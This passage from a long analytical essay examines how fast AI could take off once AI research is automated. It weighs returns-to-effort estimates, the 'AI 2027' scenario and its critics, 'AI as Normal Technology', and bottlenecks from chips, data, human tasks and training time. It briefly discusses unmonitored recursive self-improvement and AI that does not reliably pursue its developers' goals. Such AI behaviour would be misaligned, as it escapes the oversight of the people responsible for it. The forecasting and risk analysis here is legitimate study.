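The larger problem with the example is its λ of 1.40. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because two researchers working at the same time will sometimes have the same idea or get in each other's way. Ord calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect". With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would instead make progress 2.6 times as fast, so each new colleague would make the existing ones more productive. That may happen in a very small team, but it is hard to believe of a field that already has thousands of people.

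Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They blame a shortage of data and hope that the ratio is more trustworthy than the two numbers in it. This hope is reasonable because, when effort and software both grow at steady rates, the data show only how many doublings of one went with each doubling of the other. A λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits such data exactly as well as a λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505, because the ratio is the same.

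There are two ways to correct an implausible λ. If the estimate of β is reliable, we can lower λ alone, as in the table above, and progress then fades. If the ratio is more reliable, we can lower λ and β in proportion, and progress still accelerates, but more slowly. The second correction makes better use of the data, because the data come closer to measuring the ratio than either number alone. The next table uses this correction and adds *GATE*'s values, assuming throughout that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

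| λ | β | r | Each doubling takes | Time to a tenfold pace | Software improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long as the last | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% as long | 32 months | about 130,000-fold |
| 0.40 (*GATE*) | 0.32 | 1.25 | 95% as long | 6 years | about 3 trillion-fold |
| 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 124% as long | never | – |

An r above 1 therefore means only that progress accelerates. How quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which nobody has measured well. With *GATE*'s values, progress in the equation accelerates forever, but it takes six years for the pace to become ten times as fast. That would be very important, but it would not be a rapid takeoff in the sense of a year or less unless the arrival of so many AI researchers made the first doubling much shorter.

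The last column matters because software can't improve without limit. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches the limits of computation, though they don't know how far away those limits are. A 370-fold improvement seems possible, since Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. There is no comparable reason to think a three-trillion-fold improvement is possible on today's chips. If λ is low, these limits could end the acceleration before most people noticed it.

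### Why the estimates may be too high

All these estimates come from years in which AI companies were rapidly buying more chips, while the scenario in question has a fixed number of chips. The two situations may not be comparable, because some of the software progress in those years seems to have come from the chips as well as from people's ideas.

The switch to the Transformer is the best example. According to Epoch AI, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design, with different amounts of computing power. At 10¹⁵ operations, the Transformer was as good as an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much computing power. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, the advantage was 26-fold, and extending the trend to 10²³, about the scale of large training runs, gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain came from two changes, the Transformer itself and a better balance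 between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from.

This complicates estimates of r. Suppose researchers invent one method, then do nothing for five years while their company builds ever larger data centres. The method's advantage grows with scale, so measured software efficiency keeps improving, and a statistician who looks only at the researchers will credit them with five years of progress. If the company stopped buying chips, that source of progress would disappear, however many AI researchers it had. The true r for a fixed stock of chips would therefore be lower than the measured r, perhaps by a lot.

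How much lower is uncertain. Gundlach's experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, so the 20,000-fold figure extends a trend across five more powers of ten. Ho also observes that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in the computing power used to train them. He thinks better training data is the more likely explanation, and gains from data may depend less on scale.

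Experiments need chips as well as labour. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if research effort responds to computing power and labour in proportion to their shares of OpenAI's budget, automating the labour strengthens only a third of the input. Every estimate of r must then be divided by three, which lowers the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Even if software progressed tenfold a year, the adjustment would reduce r from 2 to 0.67, too low for a software explosion. An explosion is even less likely if labour and computing power are poor substitutes for each other, because Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that it would then require β to be negative, which would mean that ideas were getting easier to find.

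### Why they may be too low

Other errors make the estimates of r too low instead. Both of Ho and Whitfill's measures of effort leave out researchers whose work contributed to the result, such as academics whose ideas OpenAI used. University researchers and their computing budgets have probably grown more slowly than those of companies. Including them would therefore lower the measured growth in research effort, which would raise r because r is software progress divided by that growth.

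Most estimates also cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Much recent progress came after that stage, from training models to reason through problems and giving them better tools. Ho's higher estimate of software progress is meant to include some of this, and it is the main reason to think older values of r were too low. He writes that moving from threefold to tenfold progress a year should raise r several times over, but r depends on the number of doublings, so the increase is closer to a factor of two.

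In the simplest version of the equation, as in Solomonoff's model, the AI researchers become more numerous but not smarter. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and notes that a real intelligence explosion still has to be modelled. But a company could also use better software to train a more capable system. If a system twice as good at research is worth far more than two ordinary ones, which Chan and colleagues think possible, E grows faster than A and progress could accelerate even with r below 1.

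Existing estimates of r could also make acceleration look more likely than it is. They measure training efficiency, and nobody knows how to convert a gain in training efficiency into a number of researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". If each doubling of efficiency adds only half as much to effective research labour, the condition for acceleration rises from r > 1 to r > 2, and none of the central estimates meets it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) avoids the conversion by calculating separate returns for cheaper AI researchers and for more capable ones. In that model, acceleration requires both returns to exceed 1, so cheaper labour alone is not enough.

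The upward corrections mostly concern how much progress there has been and who produced it. The argument about chips is more fundamental and should count for more, because it concerns whether a record from years of growing computing power applies at all when that growth stops. Ho also gives it more weight. He raised his estimate of software progress, which by itself would make an explosion more likely, yet he thought one less likely than before. He still gave about a 15 per cent chance to a hundred-thousandfold improvement in software within a year.

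The past contains no period in which research labour grew enormously while computing power stood still, so better statistics on it won't settle the matter. Ho and Whitfill propose creating those conditions on a small scale. A laboratory could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find, or test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Such experiments would show how much additional researchers can achieve without additional chips, the number the formula lacks. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the most informative tests would have to be as large as the biggest training runs, so hardly anyone outside the leading AI companies could afford them.

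## 2025: "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Each side of the dispute published its best-known statement in April 2025. "AI 2027" is a month-by-month story by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the story, a company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and has a superintelligence by December. "AI as Normal Technology" is an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did.

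### From coder to superintelligence in a year

In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland explain where the story's speed comes from. They take it as given that OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, and they hold the computing power for training fixed after that, so further progress has to come from better software. They set four milestones:

1. A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. With 5 per cent of its computing power, the company can run 30 such agents for each human researcher.
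2. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job, including deciding which experiments to run.
3. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one.
4. An artificial superintelligence exceeds the best human professionals by a similar margin in every cognitive task.

"AI 2027" estimated how long people would need to cross each gap without AI, and how many times faster research would go with AI's help.

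| Milestone | Research speed-up | Human-only time to the next | Time with AI's help | Median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5× | 4 years | 4 months | (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25× | 19 years | 4 months | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250× | 95 years | 2 months | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000× | – | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

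If a step needs H years of human research, and the speed-up grows exponentially from a to b as the work gets done, the step takes H × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a) years. The second step needs 19 years of human research, which would take nine months at a constant 25 times human speed and four weeks at 250 times. If the speed rises from 25 to 250 times during the step, it takes about three and a half months. The three steps together need 118 years of human research and would take about ten months. The authors' median for the whole takeoff is about a year, because some of the estimates could be far too low. If every speed-up were half as large, the ten months would become 21.

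The speed-ups are therefore crucial, and they rest on very little data. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments. They then guessed how much abundant coding labour could help researchers use chips more efficiently. For example, putting all the chips on the most urgent project might speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and catching bugs before an experiment runs might add a factor of 1.2 to 2. Five such factors multiply to 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

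The same method gave a speedup of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high, so they turned to surveys. Six AI safety researchers had estimated that with a tenth of their computing power they would work at about 60 per cent of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent for the leading companies, whose research needs more chips, and extrapolated to 22 per cent for a thirtieth of the computing power. Staff who thought 30 times as fast would have a thirtieth of the chips for each hour of thinking, so their research would go about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then cut it by about half for losing the diversity of a human staff, which gave 26. A survey of five current or former employees of AI companies gave 24 after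 adjustments.

The agreement between 26 and 24 is less impressive than it looks, because both figures include the same factor of 2.5. The five employees' answers, to a slightly different question, ranged from about 1.5 to 20. The higher speed-ups are based on estimates from eight friends of the authors who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They estimated how much better a company would do if all its researchers matched its best one in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The median answer was 3.25 times, and two jumps of that size give the tenfold rise from 25 to 250.

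The human-only durations are guesses too. "AI 2027" assumes that AI would match OpenBrain's median researcher after the equivalent of ten years of work and its best researcher after five more, a 1.5-fold increase in total effort. The next gap is twice as wide, so it needs two more 1.5-fold increases, which raise the total from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19. Assuming ten more years instead of five would have given 60 years by the same method, and the step would take 11 months.

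Their figures imply that r, the returns to research effort, is about 4, while Davidson's latest estimate at the time was 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that estimates like his measure how little compute new methods need to match an old system, and so leave out abilities that the old methods could never reach. By analogy, Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Some correction is reasonable, but nobody has measured how large it should be.

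They also answer Thorstad's argument that if a tenth of the work stays slow, research can speed up at most tenfold. If an AI chose experiments that taught researchers twice as much, research would go twice as fast even though no experiment ran any faster. This is a good reply as long as much better experiments exist. They think such experiments do exist, because they see no sign that the best human researchers are close to a ceiling.

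Kokotajlo and Lifland are open about their uncertainty. Their 80 per cent interval for the time humans alone would need to complete the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Even if a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, they gave at least a one in ten chance that superintelligence would not arrive this century. The professional forecasters they consulted from the firm FutureSearch expected the early steps to go more slowly than they did, with medians of about seven months for the first and a year for the second.

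The story's date of 2027 was closer to the authors' single most likely year for AGI than to their medians. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the medians when *AI 2027* was published as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Several newspapers later compared 2027 with the authors' new medians, and so overstated how far they had pushed back their forecasts.

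### The timeline model and its critic

The March 2027 date came from a separate timeline model, which attracted the most detailed criticism. The computational physicist titotal (2025) examined its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One version of the model extrapolates the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured its growth. The forecasters started at 15 minutes, made the first doubling take 4.5 months, and gave about 40 per cent weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

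As in Solomonoff's model, infinitely many such doublings fit into a finite time, in this case 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed that value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035.

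The model also implied that AI's help had made AI progress about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of its own forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic, had estimated the speedup at 3 to 30 per cent. A second version of the model appeared to rest on a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of the curve. And titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data about equally well. One becomes infinite by 2030, while the other reaches a horizon of only a few months.

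Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They conceded that a graph they had shared widely did not represent their model. But they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and said that forecasters have to use judgement where data are missing. This is a fair defence of making the forecast, but the simulations added little evidence to that judgement because the authors had chosen the settings that mattered most.

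Their own revision supports that reading. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) moved the date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031 on Lifland's median settings. About two of the five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model left out diminishing returns at that stage and contained a bug. Revised settings, slower growth in chips and staff, and accounting for the chips that experiments need added about a year each. The group acknowledged that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

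The forecast takeoff also became slower. In the new model's median case, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20 per cent longer than the last, so improvements in research taste can't sustain acceleration by themselves. In the 2025 version, each doubling took about 30 per cent less time than the last. Successive doublings still got faster in 38 per cent of the new model's simulations. After allowing for factors outside the model, Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would go from doing all of a company's coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would take less than three. This period starts before AI reaches human level in most other work, so a takeoff measured from human level would be shorter. Still, Lifland, one of the two people behind the best-known forecast of a one-year takeoff, no longer thought it the most likely outcome.

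In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both men moved their dates for full coding automation about a year and a half earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. By August, the AI Futures Project had also changed its model to include the time needed to train each new system, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Over 16 months, the timeline lengthened and then partly shortened, while the modelled takeoff mostly got slower.

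### Methods, applications and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people will absorb gradually and can keep under control, and they reject the picture of it as a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much talk of AI progress mixes up three processes that run at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, developers turn them into applications, and people and organisations adopt the applications. Narayanan gives programming as an example in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are a method, and an AI code editor is an application. Adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and it may end with software tailored to each user.

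Benchmarks measure only methods. Passing a law exam shows that a model can answer exam questions, but a law firm also needs to know how often the model invents a precedent, who would notice, and who would be liable. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do.

They also see a limit on learning. Language models learned a lot easily from text that people had already written, but Narayanan argues that AI must now "learn by doing", as self-driving cars do. A company needs cars on real roads to collect experience of rare accidents, but it can't responsibly put many there until they are safe. It has to start small, learn from what goes wrong and expand gradually. If most jobs work this way, AI can't learn to do much more in them than its users have so far let it do.

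Finally, "AI as Normal Technology" argues that superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is incoherent. It says the discussion should be about power, meaning the ability to change the world, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. AI could add to that power while people stay in charge. This is a good argument against assuming that a cleverer machine would automatically take control. It matters less to the takeoff argument, which requires only that machines become much better at AI research.

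### Takeoff or only its effects

Most of the essay argues against rapid effects. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the text of "AI 2027", distinguishes bottlenecks that slow the improvement of AI, such as a shortage of chips, from those that slow the automation of the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. Narayanan appears to accept the distinction. He told O'Reilly, the technology publisher, that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would not be "an exception to these patterns" of slow adoption. A person can therefore accept nearly everything he says about adoption and still expect a rapid takeoff.

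Learning by doing, by contrast, could slow the takeoff itself, but it is probably a weak constraint on AI research. An AI company can use a new system on its own code the day the system is ready, without first persuading a regulator or customer, and experiments show fairly quickly whether an idea works.

It is a much stronger objection to the last step of the takeoff forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superintelligent AI researcher would need to improve only modestly further to surpass people at every other cognitive task, because many of its skills would transfer. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the system might be brilliant at designing AI and still need years of practice before anyone could trust it to run a hospital ward or negotiate a treaty. Takeoff would then be rapid in AI research but slow in most other work.

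AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption will be slow and that strict "speed limits" constrain progress, along with four of its other theses. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. That criticism is sound, because a slow start is compatible with either forecast.

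The speed of a takeoff matters more to Narayanan and Kapoor's safety recommendations than to their expectations for jobs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they explain that their argument about jobs rests on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse rests on resilience, meaning defences spread across society instead of restrictions on who can have the technology. They warn that governments must invest heavily in resilience or be forced into extraordinary measures later. Building these defences takes time, and a takeoff of a few months might not leave enough.

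### What the two groups agreed on

In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They still disagreed about the next decade. "AI 2027" forecast that progress would accelerate rapidly around the time AI automated AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual, year-on-year improvement.

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" have more in common than their titles suggest. Kapoor and his co-authors accepted that AI could still be failing at routine real-world tasks in 2029, and that its economic effect would nevertheless be comparable to the internet's. They agreed that nobody had found a way to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They therefore opposed letting AI control critical systems on its own, and supported openness from developers, independent audits, and governments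 able to follow what companies are building.

Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted to prevent recursive self-improvement that no outsiders were monitoring. This is their most revealing point for the takeoff dispute, because anyone sure that self-improvement will stall has little reason to guard against it. The two thus treat a rapid takeoff as unlikely but worth watching for, a weaker position than their admirers often attribute to them.

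### The record to late 2026

"AI 2027" made enough dated predictions for people to score it. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and again that August. SWE-bench Verified, in the first row, tests how well AI fixes real software problems.

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
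| Leading company's annual revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Best Chinese models behind the American leader, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects | mid-2026 | no sign by August 2026 |
| Leader secure against criminal hackers and insiders | mid-2026 | not achieved, in the authors' view |

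In February 2026 the authors estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, and in August at 70 to 90 per cent. The figure rose partly because the second assessment left out old predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, which had gone badly. Even so, this is a good record for a story that many readers dismissed as science fiction. Its section on early 2026 was titled "Coding Automation", and by that February Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its release.

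The forecast did worst on politics, public attention to AI, and how much AI was speeding up AI research. The last matters most because the speed-up drives the takeoff. Part of the shortfall arose because the authors decided they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. The small gap between companies also counts against the story, in which OpenBrain is well ahead of its American rivals. It fits Robin Hanson's expectation that nobody would get far ahead.

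None of these predictions tests the takeoff itself. The story's superhuman coder was not due until March 2027, so by late 2026 nobody could check the 25-fold or 250-fold speed-ups against real events. A forecaster can be right about revenue and coding agents but wrong about what happens once AI does all the research.

"AI as Normal Technology" is harder to score, because it predicts effects that unfold "over decades" and only 20 months have passed. Growth and employment had changed little by 2026 despite rapid progress in AI, which fits the essay's central expectation. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4 in 2025 and users complained about losing its "personality", Narayanan called this a new obstacle to switching models, which would slow adoption. Programming fits the essay less well, since large numbers of programmers changed how they worked within a year. Fast adoption is easiest in software, because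 programmers can test the output immediately and face little regulation. Software is also the work that matters most for automating AI research.

Mathematics is a similar case. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which no earlier mathematician had been able to do. This suggests that AI's usefulness in research extends beyond the level of the best people. But mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for years of experience in the outside world, so the result does little to refute the claim that AI must learn most jobs by doing them.

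According to a forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. "AI 2027" had predicted that the assistants of mid-2025 would struggle to find users, and its authors later judged this correct. The coding agents of 2026 came close to passing Narayanan's test for one profession, but the test required an assistant that could handle a person's ordinary errands without special setup.

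## 2025 to 2026: what could slow automated research

A laboratory that ran millions of automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments, people for any work AI could not do, training data, and time to train each new model. "AI 2027" made rough allowances for some of these needs, and the equation for r left most of them out. From mid-2025, economists and AI researchers examined them separately.

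### Computing power

Two inputs are substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements when each is of little use alone, like a left shoe and a right shoe. Researchers and chips could be either. A careful researcher can design one good experiment instof running ten poor ones, which reduces the need for chips. But some ideas for training large models may have to be tested on a large model, however carefully researchers think them through first.

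The elasticity of substitution, which economists also use for tasks, measures how easily chips and researchers can replace each other. They are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table assumes that chips and researchers matter equally at the start and that the number of chips stays the same.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Most that any amount of labour could achieve |
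|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330× | no limit |
| 1 | 32× | no limit |
| 0.89 | 16× | about 300× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, using 2014 to 2024 figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers in that period. For each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.58 per cent more research computing per employee. With an elasticity that high, chips and researchers look like good substitutes, and a software-driven explosion looks possible.

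They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. If a company has ten times as many chips but its largest training runs have also grown tenfold, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. Full-size experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies did not shift their spending towards people. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

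The data are too poor to choose between the two answers. Whitfill and Wu knew the ratio of research computing to training computing only for OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent a third as much on research computing as on training. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption. The data therefore can't show what happens when that number changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The ratio also may not be typical. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, cites research which found that most research and development computing went on producing data and on internal research, not on final training runs.

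The higher estimate is also uncertain. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. Even so, a value just below 1 would rule out only endless acceleration. In the table, research effort could still rise about 300-fold before the shortage of chips stopped it.

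Much depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives the right answer, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but that other small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. The Transformer's advantage over the older design quadrupled between the smaller and larger of Gundlach's test runs, so the smaller runs understated the benefit of switching at larger scale. A one-time cut in the computing power each experiment needs wouldn't remove the bottleneck for long. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests as the number of researchers grew.

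Chips are also needed to train the finished models and run the AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a shortage of chips for any of these uses can weaken the feedback.

### Tasks that still need people

A laboratory with enough chips may still depend on people for part of the work, so the weak links that economists describe can also occur within AI research. The standard equation does not capture this because it makes enough weak researchers equivalent to a strong one. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

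Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI replaces that assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his model, a more efficient AI does the same tasks with less computing power, so the same chips run more AI workers. A more capable AI can do tasks that previously needed a person. The next table shows how many times more research a laboratory with a fixed human staff can do with AI than the staff could do alone. It uses his formula and his central value of 0.61 for the elasticity between tasks.

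| AI workforce | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do nine tenths of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times the human staff | 4.2× | 10× |
| 90 times the human staff | 5.4× | 64× |

Multiplying the number of AI workers by ten raises output by less than a third if they can do only half the tasks, because people still have to do the rest. Widening the range of tasks without adding workers raises the laboratory's output to at most ten times its original level, because its workforce is only ten times its original size. Sustained acceleration therefore requires both more AI workers and a wider range of tasks they can do, and the slower of these two improvements limits the rate of progress.

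Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, with 1 as the threshold, much like r. The computing power needed for a given level of performance fell about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, so he puts the returns to efficiency at 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. He also calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work, based on how long skilled people took to do 96 of METR's tasks. He estimates the returns to capability at 3.45, well above the threshold.

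Both figures are very uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different input values, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. A more reliable result is that efficiency was the slower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with efficiency progress in the slowest fifth of its range, and in 85 per cent of those with it in the fastest fifth.

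This result is surprising if you expect the hardest tasks to hold research up, and there is some reason to doubt the capability figure. METR uses tasks that somebody could set and time, and an AI that succeeds at a task half the time hasn't automated it. Real research probably includes more very long tasks, such as choosing a direction for the next year. But even if each doubling automates only 30 per cent of the remaining human work, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, his other central values still give returns of about 1.4. A larger problem is that the model describes how far AI labour can replace human labour but leaves out chips for experiments. An explosion in the model could therefore still fail in practice for lack of experiments.

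### Adding hardware

Better software can also help engineers design better chips, and the resulting profits can pay for more of both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these connections between fields of research. Growth explodes in the model if the combined feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so hardware progress can sustain a software loop that would fade by itself. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and just 5 per cent of other research makes growth infinite within six years.

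They also find that tasks that need people do not prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. As Chan and colleagues note, nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest, so it is still unknown whether automation would spread quickly enough.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration: about 50 per cent for software improvement alone, 65 per cent for better chip technology, and 80 per cent for the production of more chips. These odds are not an independent check on the model, because they draw on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of the model's four authors.

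The feedback loops most likely to work are also the slowest, because they depend on manufacturing and construction. Adding hardware therefore makes eventual acceleration considerably more likely, but it raises the chance of a takeoff within a year much less.

### Data

A model that writes a program can run it to check whether it works. It can attempt a problem a thousand times, keep the attempts that pass the tests, and train on those. The same method works in mathematics when a computer can check the answers. Games suit it even better, and DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training against itself. Nobody can check a legal strategy or a business plan this way, because the result may take years to appear and depend on many other things.

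The difference matters more as older sources of data run short. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of AI progress. People may also have little left to demonstrate to a system that outperforms them.

AI research seems well suited to automation because a laboratory can quickly test whether a change makes training faster. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, told Transformer that this covers only part of the job. Researchers also need judgement about which experiments to run and knowledge of how to manage huge computing clusters, much of it unwritten. He imagines capturing unwritten knowledge by having every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wear a camera and narrate their work. In his scenario, collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and a series of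 such delays could stretch the takeoff by several years.

His argument is stronger for research judgement than for TSMC, because a software-driven takeoff could use existing chips. If it takes a large training run to find out whether a research decision was right, even the best-equipped laboratory can test only a few such decisions a year.

Tom Davidson expects AI to get round the shortage by learning more from less. Teenagers learn to drive with far less practice than the self-driving company Waymo needed, so learning can clearly be much more efficient. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson thinks that "the market economy will find a way". But the human example doesn't show that AI researchers would find a more efficient method within months, and Reed thinks an automated researcher would be bad at inventing new ways of learning.

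Money may not speed things up much in the meantime. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI companies. One of his projects needs experts in attacking AI systems, and he says the number of good ones to hire is limited. He warns that rushing the work would "just produce slop".

Limits on data could also make a takeoff uneven. Ord suggests that even with unlimited computing power, present methods might not surpass human level in work where there is no clear way to score the answers. AI could then become extraordinarily good at programming and mathematics within months but take years to become as good at running a company.

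### The length of each round

Even if every shortage were solved, an improved AI system couldn't help build the next one until it was finished. Ord calls the time it takes to build each system the generation time. The usual equations leave this time out because they treat improvement as continuous, as though each small gain immediately helped with further research.

Ord proves that ability becomes infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time, and ability grows without limit from round to round. The table shows how long a given number of rounds takes when the first takes a year.

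| Rounds | Each half as long as the last | Lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4… years | Halving, but never under 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 years | 1.8 years | 1.75 years |
| 10 | just under 2 years | 2.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 100 | just under 2 years | 5.2 years | 26 years |
| 1,000 | just under 2 years | 7.5 years | 251 years |

Of the three cases, only the one in which rounds keep halving in length fits infinitely many rounds into a finite time. In the other two, ability stays finite at every date, however much each round adds. Ord thinks there is almost certainly a minimum length for a round.

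Takeoff can be fast even if each round of improvement has a minimum length. Suppose every round takes three months and adds the square of current ability. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year, and passes three million three months later. This growth is much faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Conversely, if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, ability can become infinite even when each round adds less than the one before, but that takes about a hundred years. Knowing whether growth ever becomes infinite therefore helps little in predicting how fast it would be in the period people care about.

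How long a round lasts depends on the kind of improvement. An AI can rewrite the code around a model in seconds, while a better pretraining method takes months to yield gains, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The quickest rounds change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their gains to run out unless the model itself also improves.

Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more, which would allow at most four complete rounds a year. In the 17-month calculation from the estimates of r, software had to improve about 370-fold before progress became ten times as fast. Four rounds could achieve that in a year if each improved software about 4.4-fold. Software quality now doubles every 4.5 months, so it improves about 1.6-fold in three months. A rapid takeoff is therefore compatible with three-month training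 runs, but it would require much larger improvements from one model to the next than people are used to.

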